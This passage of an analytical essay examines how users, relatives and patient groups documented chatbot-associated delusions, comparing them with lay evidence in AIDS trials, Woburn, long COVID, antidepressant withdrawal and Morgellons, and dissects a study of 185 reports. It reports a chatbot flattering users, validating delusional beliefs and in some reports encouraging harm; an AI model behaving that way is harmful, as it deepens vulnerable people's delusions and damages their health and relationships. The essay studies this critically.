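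It is less clear that a sycophancy test would have protected Brooks. In early May, Adler asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. Researchers had mostly studied whether models would endorse a false statement or echo a user's politics. One dataset used 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that only volcanic activity forms mountains. A model could do well on those and still spend three weeks praising a formula its user had just invented, because the tests have no answer key for a new formula.

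The problem remained after OpenAI began looking for it. GPT-5 validated users less and challenged delusional thinking. Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford lab that compared it with GPT-4o, praised its advice but said it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable. According to Platformer, the clinicians advising OpenAI disagreed up to 29% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

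Neglect explains the release of HH much better than it explains the failures in long conversations. Better testing would have spared many users a flattering chatbot in April, but OpenAI still would not have learned from it which users' marriages had ended.

### Who noticed first

OpenAI's staff noticed the general danger early, partly because of users. In 2020 the companion app Replika ran on an OpenAI model. Adler, who worked at OpenAI at the time, later recalled that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies.

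Signs of the delusions reached OpenAI in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from delighted users. They wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said the emails had put the behaviour "on our radar". That month, a mother also complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about her son's delusional breakdown, and Brisson's relative sent his email about a sentient AI. The mother's complaint was one of seven such complaints.

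Also in March, OpenAI and MIT published their findings on heavy users. The researchers had thought of prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues considered the study too small and badly designed. The idea made no progress until months later, after reports of severe harm.

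In late April 2025, while other users were mocking ChatGPT's flattery, someone whose partner now claimed to have "the answers to the universe" started a Reddit discussion titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis". *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page by If Anyone Builds It, whose campaigners warn that AI could cause human extinction, reports that the discussion drew more than 1,500 replies, many about friends and relatives. By 1 May, Willison was warning in Fortune (2025) that people might make important life decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good.

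Forum moderators were perhaps the closest equivalent to an obstetrician like McBride, because they saw many users. The moderators of r/accelerate, a pro-AI Reddit community, announced that they had been quietly banning people who believed they had made an incredible discovery or become a god, according to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*. They had noticed a pattern, but they were running a forum, and their bans removed the posts that an investigator would have wanted to follow.

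Kashmir Hill's *Times* report on users with delusions (Longreads, 2025) brought the problem to a much larger audience. By November, she and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died.

The support groups formed late. Brisson started asking questions after his relative's crisis in March, but he and Brooks could not have started their group chat before Brooks came out of his own crisis. By the time the press described the group in July, relatives, moderators and journalists had each described the pattern. OpenAI looked at its scale later still, when its safety team analysed a sample of conversations for possible signs of psychosis or mania. That was after GPT-5 came out in August, at least five months after the emails to Altman.

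## What people learn by living with a harm

Users and relatives described delusional spirals before OpenAI measured them, but their accounts are most useful if they contain something the company's staff could not have worked out. Medicine has a much longer record of patients who said they had noticed something their doctors had missed. In AIDS research, a leukaemia cluster, long COVID and antidepressant withdrawal, they were at least partly right, though how well they could explain what they had noticed varied widely.

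### AIDS activists and the rules of drug trials

In the late 1980s, American activists, many of them with HIV or AIDS, began to argue with researchers about how to test AIDS drugs. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how they gained credibility. People have lay expertise when they lack formal qualifications but are competent enough in a technical subject that professionals have to answer their arguments.

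Researchers wanted uniform groups of patients so that differences between patients would not obscure the drug's effect. They turned away people who had taken certain other medicines, and sometimes threatened to expel participants who took them during a trial. Activists knew how patients were responding to these rules. Some patients lied to get into a trial that might save them, and others cheated once they were in. Terry Sutton, who was trying to save his sight from a viral infection, could not join one trial because he had already taken another drug for the same infection. "You only get to be a pure subject once," he told a reporter shortly before he died. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for a better trial later.

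So the rules meant to keep the data clean were corrupting them. It was hard for the researchers to discover this, because a form doesn't show when a patient has lied about his medicines.

The activists published what they learned in newsletters such as *AIDS Treatment News*, which a former computer programmer edited. They also taught themselves the science, usually by starting from a particular trial's plan and working back to the biology. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other activists. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that he would have punished a medical student for inaccuracies like those in Harrington's first talk to researchers, but he later considered Harrington an important contributor.

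Some scientists already agreed with the AIDS activists, which helped their case. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein of Yale had contrasted "fastidious" trials, which use uniform patients, with "pragmatic" ones, which accept the untidiness of ordinary medical practice. The activists argued for pragmatic trials and won broader entry rules, more varied participants and more freedom to take other medicines during a trial. Officials also listened partly because of the activists' protests, which brought more than 1,000 people to the FDA's headquarters in 1988 and again to the National Institutes of Health in 1990.

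The leading activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men, from communities that included many doctors and scientists. Patients without those advantages may know just as much about life in a drug trial but never get a meeting. One activist, who later went to medical school, told Epstein, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists."

### A map of leukaemia in Woburn

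In the early 1970s Anne Anderson, of Woburn, Massachusetts, learned that her son Jimmy had leukaemia. A neighbour mentioned that two children around the corner had it too. Anderson came to believe that the neighbourhood had far more leukaemia than normal and that the cause was in the water or the air. Her husband asked their priest, Bruce Young, to talk her out of the idea.

Young looked for figures to disprove her theory but found none. Massachusetts had no cancer registry, doctors did not have to report leukaemia, and a death certificate might list another cause. In October 1979 he put a notice in a local newspaper asking families to come to his church. When he and the families plotted the replies on a map, they found that eight of the children had lived within about half a mile of one another.

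Young showed the map to John Truman, a children's blood specialist in Boston, who called the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC). According to CDC's *Cancer in Woburn, Massachusetts* (1981), Truman had treated six children from a six-block area of the town since 1972. Like McBride with thalidomide, he had seen the patients, but the families drew the map.

Investigators from the CDC and the state confirmed 12 cases of childhood leukaemia in Woburn from 1969 to 1979, when national rates predicted 5.3. Six were in a single census tract where about 0.8 were expected. The probability of at least 12 cases arising by chance was about 0.6%. Chance could still explain the cluster, because about six in 1,000 towns with ordinary rates would have one this improbable, and the investigators went to Woburn because residents had already noticed one.

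Residents had also complained for years that their water smelled, tasted bad and stained the washing. The city tested it for bacteria and told them it was safe. The residents were right to complain, but the contamination was found only by coincidence. In 1979 someone dumped barrels of waste by a road, and the state tested the nearest municipal wells as a precaution. It found high levels of industrial solvents, which had almost certainly not come from the barrels, and closed the two wells.

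The sociologist Phil Brown saw Woburn as an example of what he called popular epidemiology. *Popular epidemiology and toxic waste contamination* (Brown, 1992) defines this as a process in which laypeople gather data and direct the knowledge and resources of experts to understand a disease, treat and prevent it, and remove the contaminants responsible. The definition doesn't require the laypeople's theory to be correct. Brown also found that residents and professionals disagreed about what counts as good data and how much statistical certainty is necessary before acting.

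The residents next worked with biostatisticians at Harvard. Volunteers telephoned households across the town about pregnancies and children's illnesses, and the researchers estimated how much water each home had received from the two wells. Lagakos, Wessen and Zelen (1986) reported in *An Analysis of Contaminated Well Water and Health Effects in Woburn* that children with access to that water had about three times the leukaemia rate of other children in the town.

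Other scientists were not convinced. In a *Comment* (1986), the epidemiologist Brian MacMahon pointed out that only one of the seven children diagnosed after 1979 had received any water from the wells, and that the excess had moved to west Woburn, which the wells had never supplied. He also asked why the researchers had accepted interviewers from the families of children with leukaemia, some of whom were suing over the water. Only six of the 235 interviewers came from these families, and leaving out their interviews made almost no difference. The small number of cases was a bigger weakness. The biostatistician Ross Prentice calculated that on one measure of exposure, removing a single child from the analysis raised the probability of a chance result from 6% to 42%.

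The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Woburn Childhood Leukemia Follow-up Study* (1997) was a more careful study, with a better model of where the water had gone. It compared children who had leukaemia with similar children who did not. The odds of leukaemia were 8.33 times as high if the mother could have drunk the contaminated water while pregnant. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 94.67, so the data were compatible with anything from slight protection to a very large increase in risk. The risk also rose with the amount of this water available to the mother, which is stronger evidence of a link, but water the children drank after birth showed no link to leukaemia. The department's own reviewers thought its draft conclusions were too strong.

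The Harvard finding on birth defects held up less well. *Modeled exposure to tetrachloroethylene-contaminated drinking water and the occurrence of birth defects* recounts that later investigators found similar rates before and after the wells closed, and concluded that the water had not caused the defects. Anderson was right that there was too much leukaemia and may well have been right about the water. Guessing the cause early did not hurt the families' case, because they needed only the number of cases and their addresses to get an investigation.

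### How patients described long COVID

In February 2020 a joint mission of the World Health Organization and China reported that people with mild COVID-19 typically recovered in about two weeks. By spring, many people who had never been ill enough for hospital were still unwell. Elisa Perego, an archaeologist in Italy, began using the hashtag #LongCovid in May. *How and why patients made Long Covid* (Felicity Callard and Perego, 2021) describes how patients found one another on social media and pressed doctors and officials to recognise a long illness with changing symptoms.

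Doctors had overlooked it partly because early research concentrated on deaths and hospital patients, and "mild" meant little more than that a patient could breathe without help. Many people who fell ill that spring couldn't get a test, so they had no proof of infection to show a doctor. A patient at home knew that she had felt better in week four, gone for a walk, and spent week five in bed, but a doctor who saw her once would have had to rely on her account.

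Members of an online support group formed a research team, now called the Patient-Led Research Collaborative, and published a first survey of 640 people in May 2020. For their larger study, *Characterizing long COVID in an international cohort* (Davis, Assaf and colleagues, 2021), they ran an online survey in nine languages from September to November 2020 and advertised it through support groups and social media. It was open to adults who had fallen ill before June and whose symptoms had lasted more than 28 days. The team analysed answers from 3,762 people in 56 countries. About 27% had tested positive for the virus or its antibodies, and the rest suspected they had been infected.

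Respondents reported 203 symptoms, and the team traced 66 of them over seven months. The most common symptoms after six months were fatigue, problems with memory and thinking, and post-exertional malaise, a worsening of symptoms after physical or mental effort. About 86% of respondents had relapses. About 45% had cut their working hours, and another 22% were not working because of their health. Davis and colleagues estimated that recovery would take more than 35 weeks for over 91% of respondents.

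That last figure applies to people who answered a long survey about their illness, most of whom the team had reached through patient groups. Someone who recovered in June had little reason to still be in such a group in September. The survey also had no comparison group, and some of the 203 symptoms are common in people who have never had COVID-19. Ballering and colleagues (2022), in *Persistence of somatic symptoms after COVID-19 in the Netherlands*, avoided both problems by following 76,422 people who were already answering regular questionnaires. Three to five months after infection, 21.4% had at least one of a set of core symptoms markedly worse than before, compared with 8.7% of similar people who had not been infected. The difference, 12.7 percentage points, is a better estimate of the share of infected people whom the virus had made ill.

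The patients had found a real illness and described its pattern well. In 2023, researchers in the US government's RECOVER study compared infected and uninfected volunteers and found that post-exertional malaise was among the symptoms that best distinguished the two groups. The patients' survey could not have shown this, but the researchers knew to ask about the symptom.

In *Evidence-based activism*, Rabeharisoa, Moreira and Akrich studied groups concerned with rare diseases, Alzheimer's disease, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and childbirth in four European countries. They use the term "evidence-based activism" for work in which a group collects its members' experiences, turns them into data, and combines them with published science to change how professionals see the problem. For example, an Irish maternity group that the health ministry did not recognize used surveys of women's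 experiences to get its concerns discussed. They found that such groups tend to cooperate with experts and seek reform from within. Collecting the accounts also changes the groups, because members may not learn what they have in common until they do it.

### Coming off antidepressants

Patients who stopped taking antidepressants described dizziness, insomnia, panic and electric shock sensations in the head, which they called "brain zaps". Some said their symptoms lasted for months. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) told doctors that withdrawal symptoms were usually mild and passed in about a week, though they could be severe if a patient stopped suddenly. As late as February 2018, two leading members of the Royal College of Psychiatrists wrote to *The Times* that the symptoms ended within two weeks in the vast majority of patients.

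Doctors might miss a longer withdrawal for two good reasons. Most drug trials were short, so they included few people who had been on the drugs for years. And a patient who becomes anxious and sleepless after stopping an antidepressant looks much like one whose depression has come back. The obvious response is to restart the drug, and if the patient then improves, that will seem to confirm both the doctor's suspicion of a relapse and the patient's suspicion of withdrawal.

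Adele Framer, who had been through a long withdrawal, started the website Surviving Antidepressants in 2011. Patients have posted thousands of histories there, each a dated record of their doses and how they felt on them. They reported that the last few milligrams were often the hardest to give up, and they advised one another to cut the dose each month by a small percentage of the current amount, so that each cut was smaller than the last. Some dissolved tablets or counted the beads inside capsules to get doses smaller than any company sold.

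Mark Horowitz, a psychiatry researcher, learned about this method from such forums while struggling to come off an antidepressant himself. He and David Taylor offered an explanation in *Tapering of SSRI treatment to mitigate withdrawal symptoms* (2019). Brain scans show that 20 milligrams of the antidepressant citalopram blocks about 80% of the serotonin transporters, the proteins it acts on, and that less than 1 milligram still blocks about 20%. Going from 20 milligrams to 10 therefore reduces the blocking only a little, while going from a small dose to nothing reduces it sharply. Patients had worked out a practical rule years before researchers connected it to the scans. Large controlled trials have yet to establish how much slow tapering helps.

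The Royal College of Psychiatrists acknowledged in May 2019 that antidepressant withdrawal could be severe and prolonged, and NICE changed its guidance that October. How often this happens is still in dispute. In *A systematic review into the incidence, severity and duration of antidepressant withdrawal effects* (2019), James Davies and John Read estimated that 56% of people who stop have withdrawal effects, and that 46% of those people, or about a quarter of everyone who stops, describe them as severe. Their data included online surveys, which people with a bad experience are more likely to fill in.

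Later reviews produced much lower figures. *Incidence of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (Jonathan Henssler and colleagues, 2024) combined 79 studies with 21,002 patients. About 31% of those who stopped an antidepressant had at least one symptom, but so did 17% of those who stopped a placebo, which suggests that the drug accounts for symptoms in roughly 1 person in 7. Severe symptoms affected about 2.8%. *Incidence and Nature of Antidepressant Discontinuation Symptoms* (Michail Kalfas and colleagues, 2025) found that, on a 43-symptom checklist, people who stopped an antidepressant had on average one more symptom than those who took a placebo or kept taking their antidepressant.

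Critics replied that patients in most of the trials behind that last result had taken the drug for only two or three months. Horowitz and colleagues (2025) surveyed 310 people in British talking-therapy services who had tried to stop taking antidepressants. Among those who had taken them for more than two years, about two-thirds reported moderate or severe withdrawal, and a quarter reported severe withdrawal. People who had taken them for under six months reported far less. Most of the people invited did not reply, and those who did described events from memory.

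The reviews are probably about right for people who take the drugs briefly, but nobody has a good figure for people who take them for years. Even the low estimate matters, because 2.8% of a million people is 28,000. The online groups were right that severe withdrawal existed and that doctors were mistaking it for relapse. They couldn't know how common it was, because people who stop without trouble have no reason to look for a forum.

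### When nobody believes the patient

Some doctors who put long COVID down to anxiety, or withdrawal down to relapse, had considered the evidence and got it wrong. Others had discounted it because of who was speaking. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker's word less credibility than it deserves. One of her main examples is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is Black.

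Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd apply the idea to medicine in *Epistemic injustice in healthcare* (2014). They argue that health professionals may assume that ill people are too emotional or confused to be reliable, and that what patients say often doesn't fit the forms in which professionals expect information. Professionals may then accept a patient's account of where it hurts but ignore the rest of what the patient tells them.

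A doctor who doubts a patient because the evidence is weak does the patient no injustice in this sense, even if the patient turns out to be right. OpenAI's support staff probably weren't acting on prejudice either when they sent Allan Brooks instructions for changing his chatbot's settings, since they probably would have sent them to anyone. A user with a history of psychosis is at greater risk of this injustice. His diagnosis is a fair reason to check his account of what the chatbot told him, but not to dismiss it, especially when someone could read the stored conversation.

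### Does experience amount to expertise?

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call "lay expertise" a contradiction in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They argue that people without qualifications who have become experts through long practice should count as experts, but that merely having had an experience gives no special insight into its cause. Lindsay Prior makes a similar point about illness in *Belief, knowledge and expertise* (2003). Patients know what their illness is like, but they are rarely trained to find out what causes it or how it spreads through a population, and they can be wrong. Some patient groups have spent years defending an explanation of their illness that later studies ruled out.

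The AIDS activists' experience seems to support this objection, since researchers began listening to Harrington only once he could talk like one of them. Collins and Evans would say that he had acquired interactional expertise, meaning he knew the field's language well enough to discuss it seriously with specialists. But Epstein reports that several leading activists later moved closer to the "fastidious" view of trials they had once attacked, and that others accused them of losing touch with the people they spoke for. Another researcher described a split in the New York group between "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. If a community's representatives have to become experts before anyone listens, they may know less about what ordinary patients are going through by the time they join a committee.

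But the activists contributed more than Harrington's virology. Because they lived among the patients, they knew that Sutton's roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible, which researchers could not have learned from a textbook. They needed the technical vocabulary mainly to get researchers to act on what they knew.

Knowing what happened can also be useful before anyone knows why. The Yellow Card scheme has never required doctors to prove a cause, and it would be odd to require it of patients. In Woburn, the count of sick children would have justified an investigation even if Anderson had been wrong about the cause. People tapering off antidepressants could also change the dose and see what followed. Thousands of such attempts, without controls, are weak evidence about how a drug works, but they led to a tapering method that a researcher could try to explain.

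A community's evidence can be poor because nobody would fund a better study. One published comment on the Harvard study agrees that the interviews were open to bias and that the researchers had not checked enough medical records, but blames much of this on a lack of funds. It argues that industry had spent heavily on criticising the studies of Woburn and Love Canal, another contaminated neighbourhood, when it could have paid independent scientists to do them properly.

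Collins, Evans and Prior are right about causes, because someone who lives through a harm can make at most a good guess at what caused it, and such a guess can remain unproved for a long time, as it did in Woburn. Their objection is much weaker against what patients observe, especially things that happen at home, between appointments, or in breach of rules the patient has promised to follow.

### What chatbot users and relatives can see

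Unlike the company or an emergency doctor, relatives of a chatbot user knew the person before the conversations began. Stored messages may show that a man wrote to ChatGPT at four in the morning, but his wife knows whether he has always been up at that hour. She can often say when he stopped sleeping, when he gave up seeing his friends and when the money began to run out. These dates would be valuable to an investigator because the company knows which version of the model was running on each of them. Neither the family's dates nor the company's records are much use alone, just as Truman's patient files did not lead to an investigation until someone drew the map.

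Only users can say whether they believed a reply, what they did after reading it, and why they came back the next night. They may also know what helped them escape the harm. Brooks escaped after putting his theory to a different chatbot, and James after recognising himself in a newspaper article. If many former users say the same few things helped, a support group could pass these on as advice before anyone understands why they work, as the antidepressant forums did. A company could also try them in its product.

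People with HIV could describe their situation while they were in it, but a deluded user can usually give a useful account only afterwards, from memory. Alzheimer's societies have met a similar difficulty. According to Rabeharisoa and colleagues, groups in Ireland and Britain used social research methods to record the needs of carers and of people with dementia, whose views were much harder to collect. The groups did not treat the carer's account as a substitute for the patient's. Groups concerned with chatbots have an advantage because many users can give a fuller account later.

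Relatives can also get the dates wrong. They may count from the day they discovered the chatbot, even if the trouble began months earlier with a lost job. A user who lives alone and has stopped answering the phone may have nobody to notice the change.

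## Turning personal accounts into comparable cases

A wife whose husband thinks he has awakened a conscious machine may fill in the same online form as a teenager who can't stop messaging a companion app. Someone has to decide whether their accounts describe the same harm before anyone can count them or compare one month's accounts with the next. Epidemiologists do this with a case definition, the written criteria for counting an account as an instance of a harm. The criteria usually cover the symptoms, the people, the place and the period. Woburn was an easy example, because a case was a child in the town with a confirmed diagnosis of leukaemia between 1969 and 1979.

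A definition for chatbot harms has to rely mostly on what people report, because no blood test can confirm that someone has been through a delusional spiral. If the definition is too broad, unrelated complaints can hide a real change. Suppose a support group hears of 20 people with delusions each month and 500 with other kinds of distress. An update that doubled the delusion cases would raise the total by only about 4%, from 520 to 540, and hardly anyone would notice.

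A definition that is too narrow leaves out real cases. If the patients who ran a long COVID survey had required a positive test, they would have lost almost three-quarters of their respondents, many of whom fell ill when tests were hard to get. A narrow definition can also determine the finding in advance. If a case must involve a chatbot that encouraged a delusion, every case will include that encouragement.

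### Morgellons

In 2002 an American mother, Mary Leitao, named her young son's condition Morgellons, a term from a seventeenth-century physician's letter. The boy had filaments on his skin that looked like dandelion fuzz. Descriptions of the condition spread online, and other people recognised their own symptoms in them, such as sores that would not heal, crawling sensations, and fibres that seemed to come out of the skin. Many dermatologists thought these patients had delusional infestation, a fixed false belief that something is living in or emerging from the skin.

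*Morgellons disease, illuminating an undefined illness* (Harvey, Bransfield and colleagues, 2009), which Leitao helped to write, is a study of 25 patients. It concedes that, strictly speaking, only one patient was "proven", the child who first received the label. The others had adopted the label after reading similar descriptions, or had received it from practitioners who used the same sources.

As enquiries from the public increased, the CDC set up a study with Kaiser Permanente, which provides health care to about 3.2 million people in northern California. In *Clinical, Epidemiologic, Histopathologic and Molecular Features of an Unexplained Dermopathy* (Pearson, Selby and colleagues, 2012), a case was any Kaiser patient from July 2006 to June 2008 who reported fibres, specks, granules or other solid material coming out of the skin, along with a skin lesion or a disturbing sensation such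 as itching or crawling. The investigators searched medical records for words like "fuzzball" and for Kaiser's code for these patients. They then read the records and telephoned the likely cases.

This definition left open whether the fibres were real or imaginary, so the investigators could find the sufferers first and examine the fibres afterwards. If they had accepted only fibres that a laboratory could trace to the body, they might have found no cases. Accepting only patients with a diagnosed delusion would have settled the dispute before the investigation began.

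The investigators found 115 cases, 104 of them through the records, which gave a rate of 3.65 per 100,000 members. The other 11 people had come forward themselves, and the investigators left them out of the rate. Doctors examined 41 of the 115. The patients were almost certainly wrong about the fibres, since most of the material the doctors collected was skin or cotton, probably from clothing. Many of the sores looked like the result of long scratching, and the investigators found no parasites, no geographical cluster and no common cause. But the patients were right that they were ill. In a survey, 54% of those who answered rated their health as only fair or poor, compared with about 18% of Californians.

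The definition depended entirely on self-report, and 34 of the 115 people described specks, granules or worms instead of fibres, so the group may have included people with several different conditions. The study had no comparison group, so the investigators could conclude little from the 78% who reported exposure to solvents through household hobbies. Pearson and colleagues could not say whether the condition was new or an old one that more people were noticing. Medical opinion has since favoured an old condition. *Insights into the Medical Evaluation of Ekbom Syndrome* classes Morgellons as delusional infestation, partly because patients' symptoms resolved with antipsychotic drugs.

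In more than three-quarters of the cases, people said their symptoms began in 2002 or later, and descriptions of Morgellons also began to appear online in 2002. The investigators said the significance of this was unclear, but a label that spreads online can affect how people explain an itch they already had. The CDC's own name for the condition, "unexplained dermopathy", means only a skin disease that nobody has explained.

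### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

The chatbot cases have no equally neutral name that everyone will use. The press popularized "AI psychosis", and some clinicians have adopted it. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues use it in a psychiatry journal article, *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (2026), and the Columbia psychiatrist Ragy Girgis discusses the cases under that name in the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* The American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) puts the term in quotation marks. Michigan Public's report on the support group uses "AI delusions" and "spirals", terms that also cover unhealthy emotional attachments.

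One medical objection to the term "AI psychosis" is that psychosis can include hallucinations and disorganised speech as well as delusions, while the reported cases consist mostly of delusions. James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, told WIRED that "AI delusional disorder would be a better term". O'Toole (2025) relayed his remark to a linguists' mailing list in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*.

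The other objection is that the name suggests the AI caused the illness. To avoid claiming a cause, *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) uses "AI-associated delusions", and *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI-associated psychosis". Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatry researcher at King's, co-wrote both papers, so even the people who work on this most closely have not settled on one term.

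John Torous and two colleagues think the popular label covers several different things. Harvard (2026) reports that they sort cases by whether the AI was the catalyst of the delusion, its amplifier, its co-author or only its object. This distinction matters when counting cases of harm. A man who has never used ChatGPT but believes it is spying on him has a delusion about AI, but his case is not evidence of how the product affects its users.

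Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, argue that these cases probably don't amount to a new disorder. They rely on an old distinction in psychiatry between the form of an experience and its content. People with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease may all believe that their neighbours are spying on them, but they need different treatment, so grouping them by what they believe would be a mistake. Machines have also long appeared in delusions. An 1810 account described a London patient, James Tilly Matthews, as believing that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him.

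The best reply is that a chatbot, unlike an air loom, answers back and can add details to a delusion over many conversations. Au Yeung and colleagues think this may be new. They also see practical benefits in recognising a distinct condition, since doctors would be more likely to ask new patients about chatbots and researchers could use the same criteria. But they note that existing diagnoses may already fit, that the label carries stigma, and that it could draw attention away from other harms, such as worsening eating disorders. They also warn that people may interpret their experiences through a label they first met online or in conversation with a chatbot. Something similar may have happened with Morgellons.

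Investigators can count cases without settling these diagnostic questions. Unlike a diagnosis, which guides a patient's treatment, a case definition only has to sort accounts consistently. For example, the Yellow Card scheme can record a rash after a new medicine without anyone identifying it as a new kind of rash.

The definition needs to be fairly narrow. In 2025, Au Yeung and colleagues defined AI psychosis as the onset or worsening of "adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged use of AI. Nielsen and Osler object that this would include an anxious person whose worry and insomnia got worse but who never lost touch with reality. The 2026 paper limits the term to psychotic symptoms and calls for psychiatrists, AI researchers and people with lived experience to agree on a working definition.

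Whether a case is counted can depend on how the definition is worded. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could predict the stock market, which would protect Europe from American tariffs. He had severe mania as well as delusions, so a definition based on delusions would include him unless it excluded mood disorders. His doctors also established that he had no personal or family history of mental illness and had not used drugs, and he was well and working full-time seven months after he left hospital, details that a short online form rarely provides.

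### The study of 185 reports

The largest attempt so far to turn a community's accounts into comparable cases is *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed forms received through the Human Line Project's website between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026. The project removed names and contact details before passing the forms to researchers at King's College London, who coded them. Etienne Brisson, the project's founder, is an author, and two of the King's authors have research funding from OpenAI for other work.

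The team received 237 responses, 137 first-hand and 100 second-hand. It removed blanks, duplicates and accounts with too little detail, which left 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand reports. Most of the second-hand reports came from close relatives (40) or partners (27). Pairs of raters with clinical experience then read each report and marked every feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. When a pair disagreed, Morrin decided.

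The raters found delusions in 102 of the 185 reports, or 55.1%. Of these people, 58 had grandiose beliefs, 35 had persecutory ones, and 47 believed that the AI was conscious. Hallucinations appeared in only 6 of the 185 reports, which supports MacCabe's complaint about the word "psychosis". But "AI-associated delusions" would not describe every report either, because the raters did not find clear delusions in 83 of them. Some of those people described compulsive use, depression or thoughts of suicide.

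In 50 of the 102 reports involving delusions, the person reporting said the chatbot had validated the user's beliefs. The full set of 185 reports included 39 hospital admissions, 31 lost jobs, 9 arrests and 4 deaths by suicide.

Only 86 reports gave a month for the start of the harm, and most of those months fell between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that OpenAI released its sycophantic update and expanded ChatGPT's memory in April, but they add that chatbot use was growing anyway. The collection dates could also have produced part of the peak, because the forms came in from August, when a crisis in June was still recent, and people whose trouble began in December had only weeks to report it.

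### How far the raters agreed

Two raters will sometimes agree by luck. If each marks most reports as "present", they will agree on many of them without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would match if each assigned the four answers at random, using each answer as often as they actually did. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agreed.

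In 70.8% of reports, the raters agreed on whether delusions were present, and kappa was 0.52. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 39% of reports by chance. Their actual agreement was about 32 percentage points higher, which is 52% of the possible 61-point improvement over chance.

That is moderate agreement on the study's most important question. The raters disagreed on about 54 of the 185 reports, and Morrin's decisions on those could have substantially raised or lowered the total of 102. The reports were short and written from memory, and did not always make clear how firmly someone held a belief or what happened when anyone questioned it.

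The raters agreed much more closely on events. They agreed completely on deaths by suicide, and kappa was 0.74 for hospital admission but only 0.35 for whether a report described a new mental illness. They agreed 93.5% of the time on harm to other people, but kappa was just 0.27 because so few reports mentioned such harm that two raters would nearly always have agreed by chance that it was absent.

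### What users and relatives reported

The two kinds of reporter gave very different pictures, as these figures from Morrin and colleagues show.

| Feature marked as present | First-hand (95 reports) | Second-hand (90 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
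| Compulsive chatbot use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

Some of these differences are expected, because relatives can notice isolation or a loss of insight that a deluded user would not report, while users know more about what the chatbot wrote. Relatives may also be more likely to report the most severe cases.

The gap in earlier diagnoses in the first row arises because the form for relatives had no question about them, so it isn't evidence that users who report for themselves are more likely to have a psychiatric history than those whose families report for them. Eight relatives mentioned an earlier diagnosis anyway, and it is unknown how many of the other 82 could have. The study's combined figure of 32.4% is therefore too low to use as an estimate for the whole group.

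The wording of the form may have affected other rows too. Relatives had to say whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships, and "Isolation" appeared again in a list of harms to tick. The form did not ask what the chatbot had said. If relatives had seen the conversations and the form had asked about them, the raters might have found validation in more than half of the reports with delusions.

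### The group's own tally

In March 2026 the Human Line Project's public tally stood at 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations, and the group said that over 60% of the people affected had no history of mental illness. The coded reports contain 4 suicides and 39 hospital admissions, but both sets of numbers could be correct.

The coded forms cover six months, while the tally goes back to the project's start in March 2025. The tally can also include people who never filled in a form, because staff and volunteers look for cases on Reddit and meet people through the support group. The group had helped 357 people by then, according to *AI chatbots often encourage delusions and self-harm, study finds* (Patriquin, 2026).

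If the tally refers to those 357 people, about 25% of them were hospitalized, compared with 21% in the coded reports. For suicide, it is fairer to compare the tally with the second-hand reports alone, because someone who has died cannot fill in a form. Those 90 reports include 4 suicides (4.4%), and the tally's 15 suicides would be 4.2% of the 357 people. The close match may be luck because there were so few deaths, and the tally may not refer to those 357 people. But the gap between 15 suicides and 4 is no reason to suspect the group of exaggerating.

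The claim about mental illness is harder to support, even though it seems to fit the study better. An earlier diagnosis is mentioned in 32.4% of the reports. Most of the other 67.6% came from relatives, who were not asked about diagnoses, so that figure does not confirm the group's "over 60%". Of the 95 people who reported for themselves, more than half had a diagnosis and at most 43 had none. For the group's figure to hold across all 185 reports, at least 68 of the 90 people described by others, or about three-quarters, would need to have had no history of mental illness. That is possible, but the forms can't show it. The group may also have meant something different by "history", since a person can be depressed for years without a diagnosis.

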